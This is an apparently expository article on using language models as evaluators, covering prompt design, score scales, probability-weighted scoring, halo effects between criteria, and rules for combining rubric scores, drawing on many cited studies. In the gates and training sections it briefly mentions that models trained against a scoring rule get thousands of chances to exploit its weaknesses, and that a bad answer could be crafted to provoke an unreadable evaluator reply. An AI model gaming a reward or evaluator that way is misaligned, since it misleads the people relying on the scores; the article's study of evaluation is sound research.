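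The order matters less for models that reason before they reply. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reducing the reasoning effort from medium to low did not change accuracy or the balance of errors. However, their evaluators were given the correct answer for comparison, so the task required little reasoning.

A prompt can also require specific evidence. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) grades school work with two calls to a model. In the first, the model finds the parts of a student's response that bear on the rubric and records them in a structured form. In the second, it gives a score using the form, the response and the rubric.

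One science question in the paper asks which plastic stretched most and how to improve the experiment. To earn the full 3 points, a student must give a valid conclusion and two improvements. The form therefore has a yes/no field for the conclusion, lists of the suggested improvements, and counts. In the paper's example, a student suggests stating the type of plastic and stating the weight on each clamp. The model records only the second suggestion and gives 2 points. A teacher can see from the form why the student lost a point and decide whether the model was right to ignore the first suggestion.

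Wang and colleagues tested three models on 6,656 responses. The table gives the quadratic weighted kappa with human scores, first for direct scoring and then for AutoSCORE:

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.701 → 0.717 | 0.533 → 0.504 | 0.150 → 0.261 |
| Biology | 0.681 → 0.743 | 0.704 → 0.660 | 0.087 → 0.063 |
| English | 0.540 → 0.629 | 0.422 → 0.490 | 0.354 → 0.447 |
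| Essays | 0.251 → 0.344 | 0.428 → 0.575 | 0.135 → 0.193 |

Agreement improved in nine of the 12 cases. It rose for every model on the English and essay tasks, whose rubrics have four or five components. The biology task mostly involves counting key elements, so it leaves less to gain, and mistakes in the first call can do more harm than good. (Wang and colleagues also write that exact accuracy on the essays rose by 26.9%, apparently for GPT-4o, but their table shows a fall from 0.280 to 0.269.)

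Trained annotators checked a sample of the extracted evidence. The model correctly judged whether the response had a valid conclusion in 90% of cases. It correctly counted the improvements to the experiment's design in 72% of cases and the key elements in biology in 86%.

The improvement could come from the form's structure, the extra analysis or both, because AutoSCORE used an extra call to analyze the response while the baseline gave a score directly. A fairer baseline would let the model write free-form reasons before its score.

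### Turning the reply into numbers

A program has to extract the scores from the evaluator's reply. Most prompts make this easier by specifying JSON, a format that pairs each criterion's name with its score. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite earlier work in which strict formats tended to harm open-ended reasoning but not classification. A developer can reduce this risk by putting a field for reasons before the scores.

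Some replies are readable but contain a score that isn't on the scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is an audit of essay scoring in which the only valid scores for each criterion were 0, 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200. The program changed any other score to the nearest valid one, rounding down from a midpoint, so 100 became 80. It also kept the original number so that others could check the effect of the rule.

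When the program can't find a score at all, it needs a fallback. Zero and the midpoint of the scale are both common choices, and either can change which proposal wins. Here are four proposals scored for accuracy by three evaluators on a 0-to-20 scale, where one reply about A and one about C are unreadable:

| Proposal | Readable scores | Average if unreadable = 0 | Average if unreadable = 10 | Average of readable scores |
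|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17, 16 | 11.0 | 14.3 | 16.5 |
| B | 13, 14, 12 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| C | 5, 4 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| D | 6, 5, 6 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

A fallback of zero ranks A below B, although both evaluators that returned a score for A scored it higher than any evaluator scored B. A fallback of 10 ranks C above D, although C's readable scores are lower. A fallback of 10 also gives someone who writes a bad answer a reason to provoke an unreadable reply from the evaluator.

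Leaving out the missing score avoids both problems in this example, but it bases the result on fewer evaluators. The missing score may also be a sign that the answer is abnormal, if the answer made the evaluator refuse or break the required format. It is safer to ask the evaluator again and, if that fails too, to record the failure separately from the scores.

### Yes/no items, short scales and long scales

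A yes/no item leaves the evaluator the least room for interpretation. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) uses such items to check whether responses comply with regulations. For example, one item for transparency is whether the response contains claims presented as coming from a human. The paper provides 49 cases with expected answers, so a developer can see which items an evaluator gets wrong, which a single transparency score would not show.

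Good items are hard to write. For the Moon question, "states that the cycle takes about 29.5 days" is an excellent item, but only someone who knows the answer can write it. A system that receives arbitrary questions would need a model to write the items, and a model that gives the cycle as 27.3 days would write a bad one. General items such as "contains no false claims" avoid this problem, but they are as hard to judge as the original criterion.

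Short scales, such as 1 to 5, suit qualities that come in degrees, and a prompt can describe every level. But these scales produce many ties. Long scales, such as 0 to 100, separate similar answers better, but a prompt can't usefully describe all 101 levels. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) scored one quality at a time, using both kinds of scale. Its 0-to-100 prompt described only the two ends of the scale.

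Vaugrante and Hagendorff had each model rate the same sentences on four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100. They then converted every score to the 1-to-7 scale. The two finer scales (0 to 1 and 0 to 100) had an average bias of 0.08 points, compared with 0.15 for the coarser ones, and an average error per sentence of 0.44, compared with 0.55.

Part of this advantage comes from rounding. The gold ratings were averages over 10 or 15 people, so they usually fell between whole numbers. If people rated a sentence 4.4 on average, a perfect evaluator limited to whole numbers would give 4 and miss by 0.4, while one using the 0-to-100 scale could give 57, which converts to 4.42. The finer scales might do no better when the gold labels are whole numbers.

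The scale from −3 to 3 has as many levels as the 1-to-7 scale, but evaluators rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the models read 0 as "neutral". A harmless sentence should get −3, the lowest level of toxicity. Giving it 0 is equivalent to rating it 4 out of 7. Longer prompts that explained the levels reduced the error.

DecentLLMs could have the same problem, because its prompt defines 10 out of 20 as neutral. It's unclear whether an answer that makes no factual claims should get 10 for "factual fabrication", because the criterion hardly applies, or 20, because nothing is fabricated.

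*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces much of the inconsistency between scoring formats to the final stage of processing, where the model converts its judgment into the required output. A model may therefore give different scores on two scales even when its judgment is much the same.

### Weighting scores by their probability

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a unit of text such as a word, part of a word or a number. The program normally receives only the token the model writes, but G-Eval, a method Liu, Iter and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses the probabilities.

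As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the model first writes a list of steps for evaluating a criterion such as coherence. The program then adds these steps to the prompt and reads the probability of each score from 1 to 5. The result is an average weighted by probability:

score = Σ s · p(s) / Σ p(s)

Here s is a possible score, p(s) is its probability, and both sums run over all the possible scores. Suppose an evaluator assigns these probabilities for two answers:

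| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.8 |

For answer A, the sum is 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.2. The most likely score is 4 for both answers, so ordinary scoring would probably produce a tie, but the weighted scores put A ahead. G-Eval's last step divides each weighted score by the maximum score, which gives 0.84 for A and 0.76 for B.

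Dividing by Σ p(s) matters when the model might write something other than a score. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) omits this division in its version for a 0-to-100 scale. In its example, an evaluator assigns a 60% probability to 30 and 40% to 40, so the score is 34. If a tenth of the probability instead went to words such as "The", leaving 54% for 30 and 36% for 40, the sum would drop to 30.6, even though the relative probabilities of 30 and 40 hadn't changed. Dividing by 0.9 would bring the score back to 34.

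*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that G-Eval's scores correlate better with human judgments than those from direct prompting, particularly for subtle criteria such as coherence. But the method requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers. It may also gain little when the model gives reasons before the score, because the reasons often leave nearly all the probability on one number. If the evaluator wrongly puts nearly all the probability on a high score for a false claim, the weighting can't correct the error.

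### Do the scores measure separate things?

When an evaluator scores all the criteria in one reply, it generates each score with the earlier ones in its context. A high score for accuracy can therefore raise the score for logic, which would be a halo effect. As a result, three separate scores may reflect only one judgment.

*Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports early experiments in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 both marked summaries down for reasons unrelated to the quality they were scoring. GPT-4 was also sometimes too generous for its scores to be useful, giving full marks for consistency to every summary from one system.

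Scores on different criteria should rise and fall together to some extent, because good answers tend to be good in several ways, so a correlation between them isn't enough to show halo. Suppose experts write five answers to the Moon question and beginners write five more. The experts will mostly get both the facts and the reasoning right, and the beginners will make both kinds of mistake. Even a perfect evaluator's scores for accuracy and logic would then be strongly correlated.

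Sunkavalli's audit deals with this by first estimating how good each essay is. It covered 12 evaluators and 2,377 student essays. For the main test of halo, the evaluators scored 977 Portuguese essays on five criteria from Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model of the form

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k

where P_k is the probability that the evaluator gives level k, θ is the quality of the essay, α is the evaluator's severity, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, ρ allows for differences between repeated runs, and τ_k is the difficulty of reaching level k. The model predicts a score for every essay and criterion, and halo shows up in what it fails to predict.

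For example, suppose the model predicts that an evaluator will give an essay 120 for grammar and 120 for argument, but the evaluator gives 160 for both, 40 points above each prediction. If it scores another essay 40 points below the predictions on both criteria, and the pattern continues, something other than the essays' estimated quality links its scores. Sunkavalli's measure, the *residual halo*, is the average correlation between these deviations over all pairs of criteria. It averaged 0.26 for the 12 evaluators and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The raw correlations were much higher, at 0.48 to 0.79.

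Sunkavalli then had six of the cheaper models rescore 125 of the essays, with a separate call for each criterion. The median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. Unlike the main audit, this experiment wasn't registered in advance and didn't include the more expensive models. The result may also be misleading because the evaluators ran with a setting that adds some randomness to their replies. In a single call, a randomly high first score can pull up the rest, whereas separate calls make the random errors independent. That would lower the correlation between scores even if the evaluator interpreted the criteria no better than before.

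Whether language models show more halo than people remains unresolved. The registered analysis compared the evaluators' average of 0.26 with an average of 0.15 for trained human raters, which suggested that the models were worse. But the humans had scored different essays, in English, on different criteria. When Sunkavalli had the models score those English essays on the same criteria, the result reversed:

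| Essay set | Models, median | Models, range | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The measure is also unstable. The same human raters had residual halos of 0 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the statistical model to them alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 when the fit included the language models. Sunkavalli therefore treats the question as open and calls for a registered comparison on the same essays.

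Another way to test for halo is to change one quality of a text and see which scores change. For example, adding grammatical mistakes to the Moon answer should lower its score for fluency but not for accuracy. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed 18 types of edit to target particular qualities from a list of 11, and found that the models confused criteria. This approach doesn't need an estimate of overall quality, because it compares each text with an edited version of itself.

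*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) applies a similar idea to evaluators in general. A good evaluator should react to a small edit that changes the quality being judged and ignore edits that don't. Agreement with gold labels isn't enough, because evaluators that were blind to that quality still reproduced 55 to 67% of the labels in five public collections.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found what looks like an extreme case of overlap between criteria in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a language model judges chatbot answers. For most criteria, the correlations with one another were above 0.93. They call this *factor collapse*, because several criteria behave like one underlying factor.

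These correlations don't prove halo either, since the better chatbots may have been better in every way. But with or without halo, two scores with a correlation of 0.93 share about 86% of their variance, so the second adds little information about those answers. The second score might still help with unusual answers, such as a fluent one that is completely wrong, if the evaluator can tell the two qualities apart.

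Feuer and colleagues also examined how much of the variation in an evaluator's overall verdicts its criterion scores could explain. For one evaluator, DeepSeek-R1-32B, the scores left over 90% of it unexplained, so its verdicts must have depended on something outside the rubric, or on chance. When a developer asks for both criterion scores and an overall verdict, the scores may not be the reasons for the verdict.

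### One call or several?

Separate calls seem to reduce halo, but they don't necessarily make the scores more accurate. The research organization RAND compared five ways to prompt an evaluator, using five models and four expert-graded benchmarks. The methods were putting the whole rubric in one prompt, splitting the rubric into its criteria, using a list of items, having a model help write the prompt (metaprompting), and optimizing the prompt automatically with a tool called DSPy.

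*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the single rubric reduced average error the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the rubric consistently did worse than simpler methods. Lists of items sometimes helped small models or tasks with many criteria, while metaprompting and DSPy often added noise or fitted their test data too closely. In several cases the single rubric matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost.

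This result is compatible with Sunkavalli's because RAND measured how close the scores came to those of experts, while the essay experiment measured how separate the scores were from one another. An evaluator that sees the whole rubric can tell which fault belongs under which criterion. If it sees only "logic", it may take marks off for a false premise that already lost marks under "accuracy" in another call. Separate calls can therefore keep one score from influencing another but still count the same fault twice.

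The number of calls also rises with the number of criteria. With DecentLLMs' nine evaluators, ten proposals and five criteria, a separate call for every proposal and criterion would raise the total from nine calls to 450. Each call could instead cover one criterion for all ten proposals, which would take 45 calls. This prevents an evaluator's score on one criterion from affecting its score on the next, but still lets it compare the proposals.

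Sunkavalli's audit made 110,571 calls for about $460, or 0.4 cents each. At that price, 450 calls per question would cost about $1.90. Stronger models would cost more, and so would long proposals, because every call repeats the question and at least one proposal. The calls can run at the same time, so the delay need not grow in proportion to the number of calls.

The choice between a single call and a separate call for each criterion depends on how the system uses the scores. If it only adds them up to rank proposals, a single call with the whole rubric is the sensible default. Separate calls make more sense when one score matters by itself, for example when a system rejects any proposal with a low score for accuracy. A compromise that uses fewer calls is to score that criterion in its own call and the rest together.

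Evaluators also need testing on each criterion separately. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, evaluators agreed closely on scores for defense but much less on scores for harm. Averaging agreement across the two criteria would have hidden the lower agreement on harm.

### Are DecentLLMs' five criteria separate?

Jo didn't test this, although the criteria overlap and each evaluator gives all five scores in one reply. The published results contain only totals, so nobody can calculate the correlations from them.

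Factual errors alone can't bring a total below 60, because only two of the criteria concern facts. In Jo's example with ten proposals, all eight honest evaluators gave worker 4's wrong answer 50 or less, so each must have taken at least 10 points off for instructions, context or logic. This could be a halo effect, but the answer may also have been badly reasoned.

Halo wouldn't necessarily make DecentLLMs choose worse answers. Suppose an evaluator spots that a fluent, relevant answer is false. If it scored the criteria independently, the total might still be 60. With a strong halo, the false claims would also lower the other scores, and the total might be 20. The lower total is more useful if the goal is to choose correct answers. But if the evaluator misses the error, halo lets the answer's fluency raise its factual accuracy score.

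Jo could settle the question with a small experiment that changes one fact in each of several correct answers and records which of the five scores fall. If all five fell, they would carry little more information than one score, and DecentLLMs could ask for a single score instead. If mainly the two factual scores fell, the system could give those criteria more weight.

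## How should scores on several criteria become one?

To choose a proposal, a system has to rank score vectors, and different rules can pick different winners. Here are two hypothetical answers, scored from 0 to 20 on the DecentLLMs criteria:

| Criterion | Sound answer | Polished answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 16 | 18 |
| Factual fabrication | 16 | 4 |
| Instruction inconsistency | 14 | 19 |
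| Context inconsistency | 14 | 19 |
| Logical inconsistency | 15 | 18 |

The polished answer reads better but contains a made-up fact. It still scores well on contradiction, because a made-up fact doesn't necessarily conflict with an established one.

### Eight rules

In the formulas below, s_c is the score on criterion c, w_c is that criterion's weight, and n is the number of criteria.

| Rule | Formula | Sound answer | Polished answer |
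|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | Σ s_c | 75 | 78 |
| Weighted sum (fabrication counts double) | Σ w_c s_c | 91 | 82 |
| Points with penalties | (points earned − penalties) / points available | 0.738 | 0.675 |
| Minimum | min s_c | 14 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | (Π s_c)^(1/n) | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| Gate, then sum | Σ s_c if fabrication scores at least 10, otherwise reject | 75 | Rejected |
| Strict priority order | Compare the top criterion first, and the next only to break a tie | Wins if fabrication comes first | Wins if contradiction comes first |
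| Keep every unbeaten proposal | Drop a proposal only if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on one | Kept | Kept |

DecentLLMs appears to use an equal sum, in which a point on one criterion is worth a point on any other. The polished answer scores 12 points lower than the sound one on fabrication but 15 points higher on the other four criteria combined, so it wins. A weighted sum still lets points on other criteria offset a low fabrication score, but at a different rate. The sound answer wins if fabrication counts more than 1.25 times as much as each of the other criteria. But even if fabrication counted double, the polished answer would win if it were 25 points ahead on the other four.

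The penalty rule in the table replaces the fabrication score with a 20-point deduction for any made-up fact, then divides the result by the 80 points available on the other four criteria. This rule suits faults that an answer should get no credit for avoiding. An answer can still offset the deduction with points from the other criteria, and here any penalty below 15 points would leave the polished answer ahead.

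If the combined score is the minimum, an answer that scores 14 on every criterion gets the same result as one that scores 14 on one criterion and 20 on the rest. A *soft minimum* stays close to the lowest score but also depends partly on the others. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) uses one to combine the parts of a criterion.

In a geometric mean, a fall from 8 to 4 on one criterion lowers the result by the same proportion as a fall from 20 to 10. A zero on any criterion makes the result zero, which a developer can avoid by starting the scale at 1.

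A gate assumes that nothing can make up for failing the criterion. Once an answer has passed, its scores can offset one another again.

Under a strict priority order, a one-point lead on the top criterion outweighs any lead on the others. Ties are uncommon on a 21-level scale, so the lower criteria would rarely affect the result, and a one-point difference may be random error. Grouping the scores into a few broad bands would reduce this problem.

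The last rule needs no weights, but it often keeps too many proposals. If ten proposals had random, unrelated scores on five criteria, it would keep about eight on average. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so it would keep fewer, but the system would usually still need a second rule to choose among them.

### What a sum takes for granted

Adding scores assumes that the steps on a scale are equal. The three levels in the Moon rubric, numbered 0, 10 and 20, are *ordinal*, meaning that they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Suppose one answer scores 10 for both accuracy and logic, and another scores 0 for accuracy and 20 for logic. Both total 20. If the developer had kept the same descriptions in the same order but numbered the middle level 12, the first answer would win by 24 to 20. If the middle level were numbered 8, the first answer would lose by 16 to 20.

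Gates, priority orders and the rule that keeps unbeaten proposals don't have this problem, as long as the developer renumbers the gate's threshold too. The developer can also convert the evaluator's scores to a human scale. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) does this by matching ranks, so a score higher than 80% of the evaluator's scores becomes the score higher than 80% of the human ones. This needs a small set of human ratings.

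Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. An evaluator might give relevant answers 18 for relevance and irrelevant ones 4, but give sound reasoning 14 for logic and unsound reasoning 10. An answer then loses 14 points for being irrelevant and 4 for unsound reasoning, so relevance has 3.5 times the influence of logic. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this difference a criterion's *reward gain*, the average score of answers that satisfy the criterion minus the average score of those that don't.

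Stretching the scores can give every criterion the same gain, but it also stretches their errors. In the example, multiplying the logic scores by 3.5 would turn a random error of 3 points into one of 10.5. When Fan and colleagues equalized the gains with Mistral-7B as the evaluator, using gold labels to get the gains exactly right, the share of groups of answers that it ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Capping each criterion's scores at a typical low and a typical high value for the current group of answers worked better. This stops one extreme score from deciding the ranking.

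Correlated criteria also distort a sum, by counting the same quality more than once. The polished answer's scores of 19, 19 and 18 for instructions, context and logic may all reflect a general impression of good writing (the halo effect). If so, good writing has 60% of the weight in the total. Averaging these three scores into one and adding the two factual scores gives the sound answer 46.3 and the polished answer 40.7, which reverses the result of the equal sum.

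Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, analyze this problem mathematically. Their upper bound on the chance of preferring the worse of two answers falls as this ratio rises:

(Σ w_c μ_c)² / (variance of the weighted errors)

Here μ_c measures how strongly criterion c favors the better answer. Suppose two criteria each have strength μ and error variance σ². If their errors are independent, adding their scores gives a ratio of (2μ)²/(2σ²), or 2μ²/σ². If the second criterion only repeats the first, including its errors, the ratio is (2μ)²/(4σ²), or μ²/σ², the same as for one criterion.

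Estimating μ requires gold labels, but the correlations can be estimated without them. Shen and colleagues therefore transform the scores to remove the correlations, then weight the transformed scores equally. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, this method picked the better answer in 73.3% of 350 pairs from JudgeBench, compared with 70.0% for equal weights on the original scores and 72.4% for weights chosen by a language model. The lead over the model's weights is about three pairs, but the three methods ranked in the same order on a second benchmark with 10,200 human preferences.

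Some criteria also make sense only if the answer satisfies another criterion. "Explains why the cycle is longer than the Moon's orbit" assumes that the answer gives the right length for the cycle. A sum can give credit for the explanation even when the length is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) records such dependencies in a graph and accounts for them before calculating the total.

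### HealthBench and Autorubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, assigns each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for harmful or misleading content. A response's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available. Suppose a conversation has criteria worth 10, 6, 4 and −8. A response that meets the first, third and fourth gets (10 + 4 − 8)/20, or 0.3. One that meets only the third and fourth gets −0.2.

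Published accounts disagree about how to handle negative scores. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) limits each response's score to between 0 and 1. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) applies these limits only to the average over all conversations, so a single conversation can score below zero. The second rule is more likely to be correct, because that paper presents it as the official protocol. If a model scores 0.6 on one conversation and −0.4 on another, its average is 0.3 under the first rule and 0.1 under the second. Limiting each score could also give a useless answer and a dangerous one the same score of 0.

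Autorubric, the software framework by Rao and Callison-Burch, uses the same fraction but limits each answer's score to between 0 and 1. It accepts yes/no criteria and graded ones, whose levels the developer maps to values from 0 to 1. If a rubric contains only penalties, the fraction has no positive points to divide by, so the answer starts at 1 and loses each triggered penalty's share of the total penalty weight. With penalties of weight 3 and 1, an answer that triggers only the smaller one scores 0.75.

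An Autorubric evaluator can also return "cannot assess" for a criterion. The developer chooses how to treat this verdict, and the choice can decide which answer wins. Suppose the evaluator can't tell whether the polished answer's made-up fact is real. If the system skips that criterion, the polished answer's other four scores average 18.5, and it beats the sound answer, which averages 15. If the system counts the criterion as zero, the polished answer totals 74 and loses to the sound answer's 75.

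When an evaluator can't score a criterion, skipping it rewards claims that nobody can check, while counting it as zero penalizes true but obscure claims. On a penalty criterion, where zero means that the fault is absent, counting it as zero has the opposite effect. Rao and Callison-Burch skipped such criteria in their benchmark tests unless they noted otherwise. For a criterion as important as fabrication, asking another evaluator would be safer than skipping it or counting it as zero.

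### Where the weights come from

The simplest way to set the weights is to have the developer or an expert choose them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label each criterion, then converts the labels to numbers chosen by hand: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. These numbers are fairly arbitrary. For instance, four optional criteria outweigh one essential criterion, and nothing in the method shows that they should.

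A language model can also compare the criteria two at a time, choosing the more important one in each pair. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), weights from such comparisons improved accuracy at picking the preferred answer by up to 5.79% over equal weights. Five criteria require ten comparisons, but 20 require 190. The model may also lack the knowledge to tell which criteria matter in a specialized field such as medicine.

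A criterion's weight can depend on how reliably an evaluator can judge it, as well as on its importance. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) criticizes equal weights for ignoring this reliability. Tone, for example, is harder to judge than length. But reliability can't replace importance, because a rule that simply favored reliable criteria would give length more weight than truth in many rubrics.

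Human ratings are a third source of weights. If people have graded answers both overall and on each criterion, *regression* can find the weights that best reproduce the overall grades. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for four chemistry exam questions whose criteria had no published weights. The fitted weights clustered near whole numbers and explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the grades for three of the questions. The regression had probably recovered a fixed point scheme that the graders were already using.

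Overall ratings without such a scheme are harder to reproduce. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) describe a method from 2024 in which GPT-3.5 answers nine questions about a conversation with a computer-help chatbot. Eight concern qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and the ninth is how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4. A small neural network takes the probabilities that GPT-3.5 assigns to the possible answers and predicts the satisfaction rating that a particular person would give. The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings that 24 people gave to synthetic conversations and tested it on 223 conversations with real users.

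| Method | Typical error (points) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own satisfaction score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Network using only the satisfaction question | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Network using all nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The extra criteria clearly helped, but the last row is puzzling. Hashemi and colleagues write that the full network explains about three quarters of the variance in the ratings, which would require a correlation of at least 0.87. One possible explanation is that they calculated correlations separately for each person. Much of the improvement in error could then come from learning how generously each person usually rates, which wouldn't help to choose between answers.

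The network did much better, reaching a correlation of 0.72, when it also received people's answers to the eight detailed questions. GPT-3.5's scores on the individual criteria were therefore a bigger obstacle than the rule for combining them. A newer evaluator may give better scores.

Other experiments suggest that weights matter less than the criteria and the scores. In Shen and colleagues' test on JudgeBench, GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time with no rubric. It was right 42.9% of the time with criteria that a model wrote without seeing any sample answers, and 70.0% with better criteria and equal weights. Correcting the weights for correlation added only 3.3 points. Gunjal and colleagues found that a model trained with rubrics scored 37.2% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations when the criteria had importance labels, and 38.8% when they didn't.

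### A formula or an overall score?

A system can show the evaluator the rubric and ask for one overall score instead of using a formula. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two approaches by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions in medicine and science. For each question, a stronger model had written 7 to 20 criteria using a reference answer. GPT-4o mini then graded the small model's answers. In one version, it checked each criterion separately, and a formula added up the results using the weights listed above. In the other, it read all the criteria and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

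The overall rating produced the best models. They scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench than models trained with a 1-to-10 rating and no rubric. That figure shows the value of the rubric, not of choosing an overall rating over a formula. The formula and the overall rating also differ in more than how they combine scores, because the evaluator receives one criterion at a time for the formula and the whole rubric for the overall rating.

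*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes a similar comparison on medical questions, using versions of Qwen3-4B trained with the same criteria under different rules. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the results on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measures how well the trained model meets HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

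| Rule used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The overall score did better than the weighted sum on both measures, but every scoring rule left the model's answers less appropriate than before training. Changing the weights didn't help, with appropriateness at 25.3. In science, however, switching to an overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness.

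A formula whose weights are fitted to data can be more accurate than an evaluator that follows a rubric. *JudgeProfile* (2026) used human-style preference labels to find the six attributes that best predicted which answer people would prefer. A formula with fitted weights for those attributes was 1.75 to 2.8 percentage points more accurate than an evaluator given the same six as a rubric. Fitting used a median of 2,131 labeled pairs per data source, more than many developers have.

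Both training experiments also give the model thousands of chances to exploit weaknesses in the rule. Choosing among ten finished proposals gives fewer such chances, so the differences between rules may be smaller there.

A formula also lets anyone see why an answer won, and a developer can change the weights without scoring the answers again. An overall score may depend on things outside the rubric, as DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts did on Arena-Hard Auto.

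### Gates

The argument for gates is that a sum lets an answer make up for a fatal flaw with points from other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this effect by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Under a weighted sum, deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, while naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3. An answer could therefore omit its most important advice and still score higher. When the same criteria had to be met together in groups, naming an item without analyzing it lowered the score by 0.3 points.

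The simplest gate multiplies the total by 1 if the answer passes and by 0 if it fails. *CARE* (2026) uses several such gates, so failing any of them makes the score zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly less strict version for questions about images. It divides the criteria into essential and additional. An answer scores zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them, but it can partly satisfy one and keep its weighted sum.

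The drawback of gates is that one noisy score can reject a good answer. Suppose a rubric has five gates, each of which wrongly rejects 5% of valid answers. If the errors are independent, the gates together reject 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of valid answers. To keep the total at 5%, each gate could wrongly reject only about 1%. Halo would lower the total by making the errors overlap, but never below the 5% that a single gate rejects.

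A related weakness of the minimum is that random errors in the scores bias it downward. If an answer deserves 15 on all five criteria and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, its lowest score will average 12.7.

Requiring a second evaluator to confirm each failure would reduce false rejects. If the two evaluators' errors were independent, each gate would wrongly reject 0.25% of valid answers, and five gates would reject about 1.2%. But the gates would also miss more real faults. If each evaluator catches 80% of fabrications, both would catch a given fabrication only 64% of the time.

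A false reject matters less when there are more valid proposals. With four valid proposals and independent errors, the five original gates would reject all four only about 0.3% of the time. But errors on similar answers are unlikely to be independent. An evaluator that mistakes a true but obscure fact for a fabrication will probably reject every proposal that contains it, so the gate will favor answers that omit it.

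For a system like DecentLLMs, a reasonable compromise is to reject any answer that fails on fabrication, then sum the scores of each remaining answer. This would reject the polished answer without allowing the sound one to be rejected for a low score on any of the four other criteria. The system would also need a rule for when every answer is rejected, such as returning no answer, since a sum always produces a winner.

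## How well do the scores tell correct answers from incorrect ones?

Every rule for combining scores depends on the evaluator noticing faults. If an evaluator had missed the made-up fact in the polished answer and given that answer 18 for fabrication instead of 4, it would have won under all eight rules.

### Agreeing with people and catching errors

Many tests of evaluators measure whether an evaluator prefers the same answers as people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement as the chance that the evaluator and a randomly chosen person vote the same way on a random question. By this measure, an evaluator can agree with people more than people agree with one another. For example, if three people vote A, A and B, one of the three pairs of people agrees, but an evaluator that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

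High agreement with human raters shows that an evaluator can predict what people prefer. It is weaker evidence that the evaluator can recognize correct answers, because people miss errors too. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *JudgeBench* that crowd workers facing a hard problem may favor whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. They argue that an evaluator should check first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if two answers are equal on both.

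An evaluator can compare a proposed answer with its own solution if it can solve the problem. Otherwise, it has to rely on signs that usually accompany correct answers, such as fluent prose, a confident tone and orderly steps. These signs help identify careless writers' mistakes, but a language model's mistakes are often as fluent as its correct answers. For example, an evaluator that can't determine the length of the lunar cycle has no basis for choosing between 27.3 and 29.5 days, so it will tend to favor the better-written answer. An evaluator that would itself answer 27.3 days will mark down the correct answer of 29.5 days.

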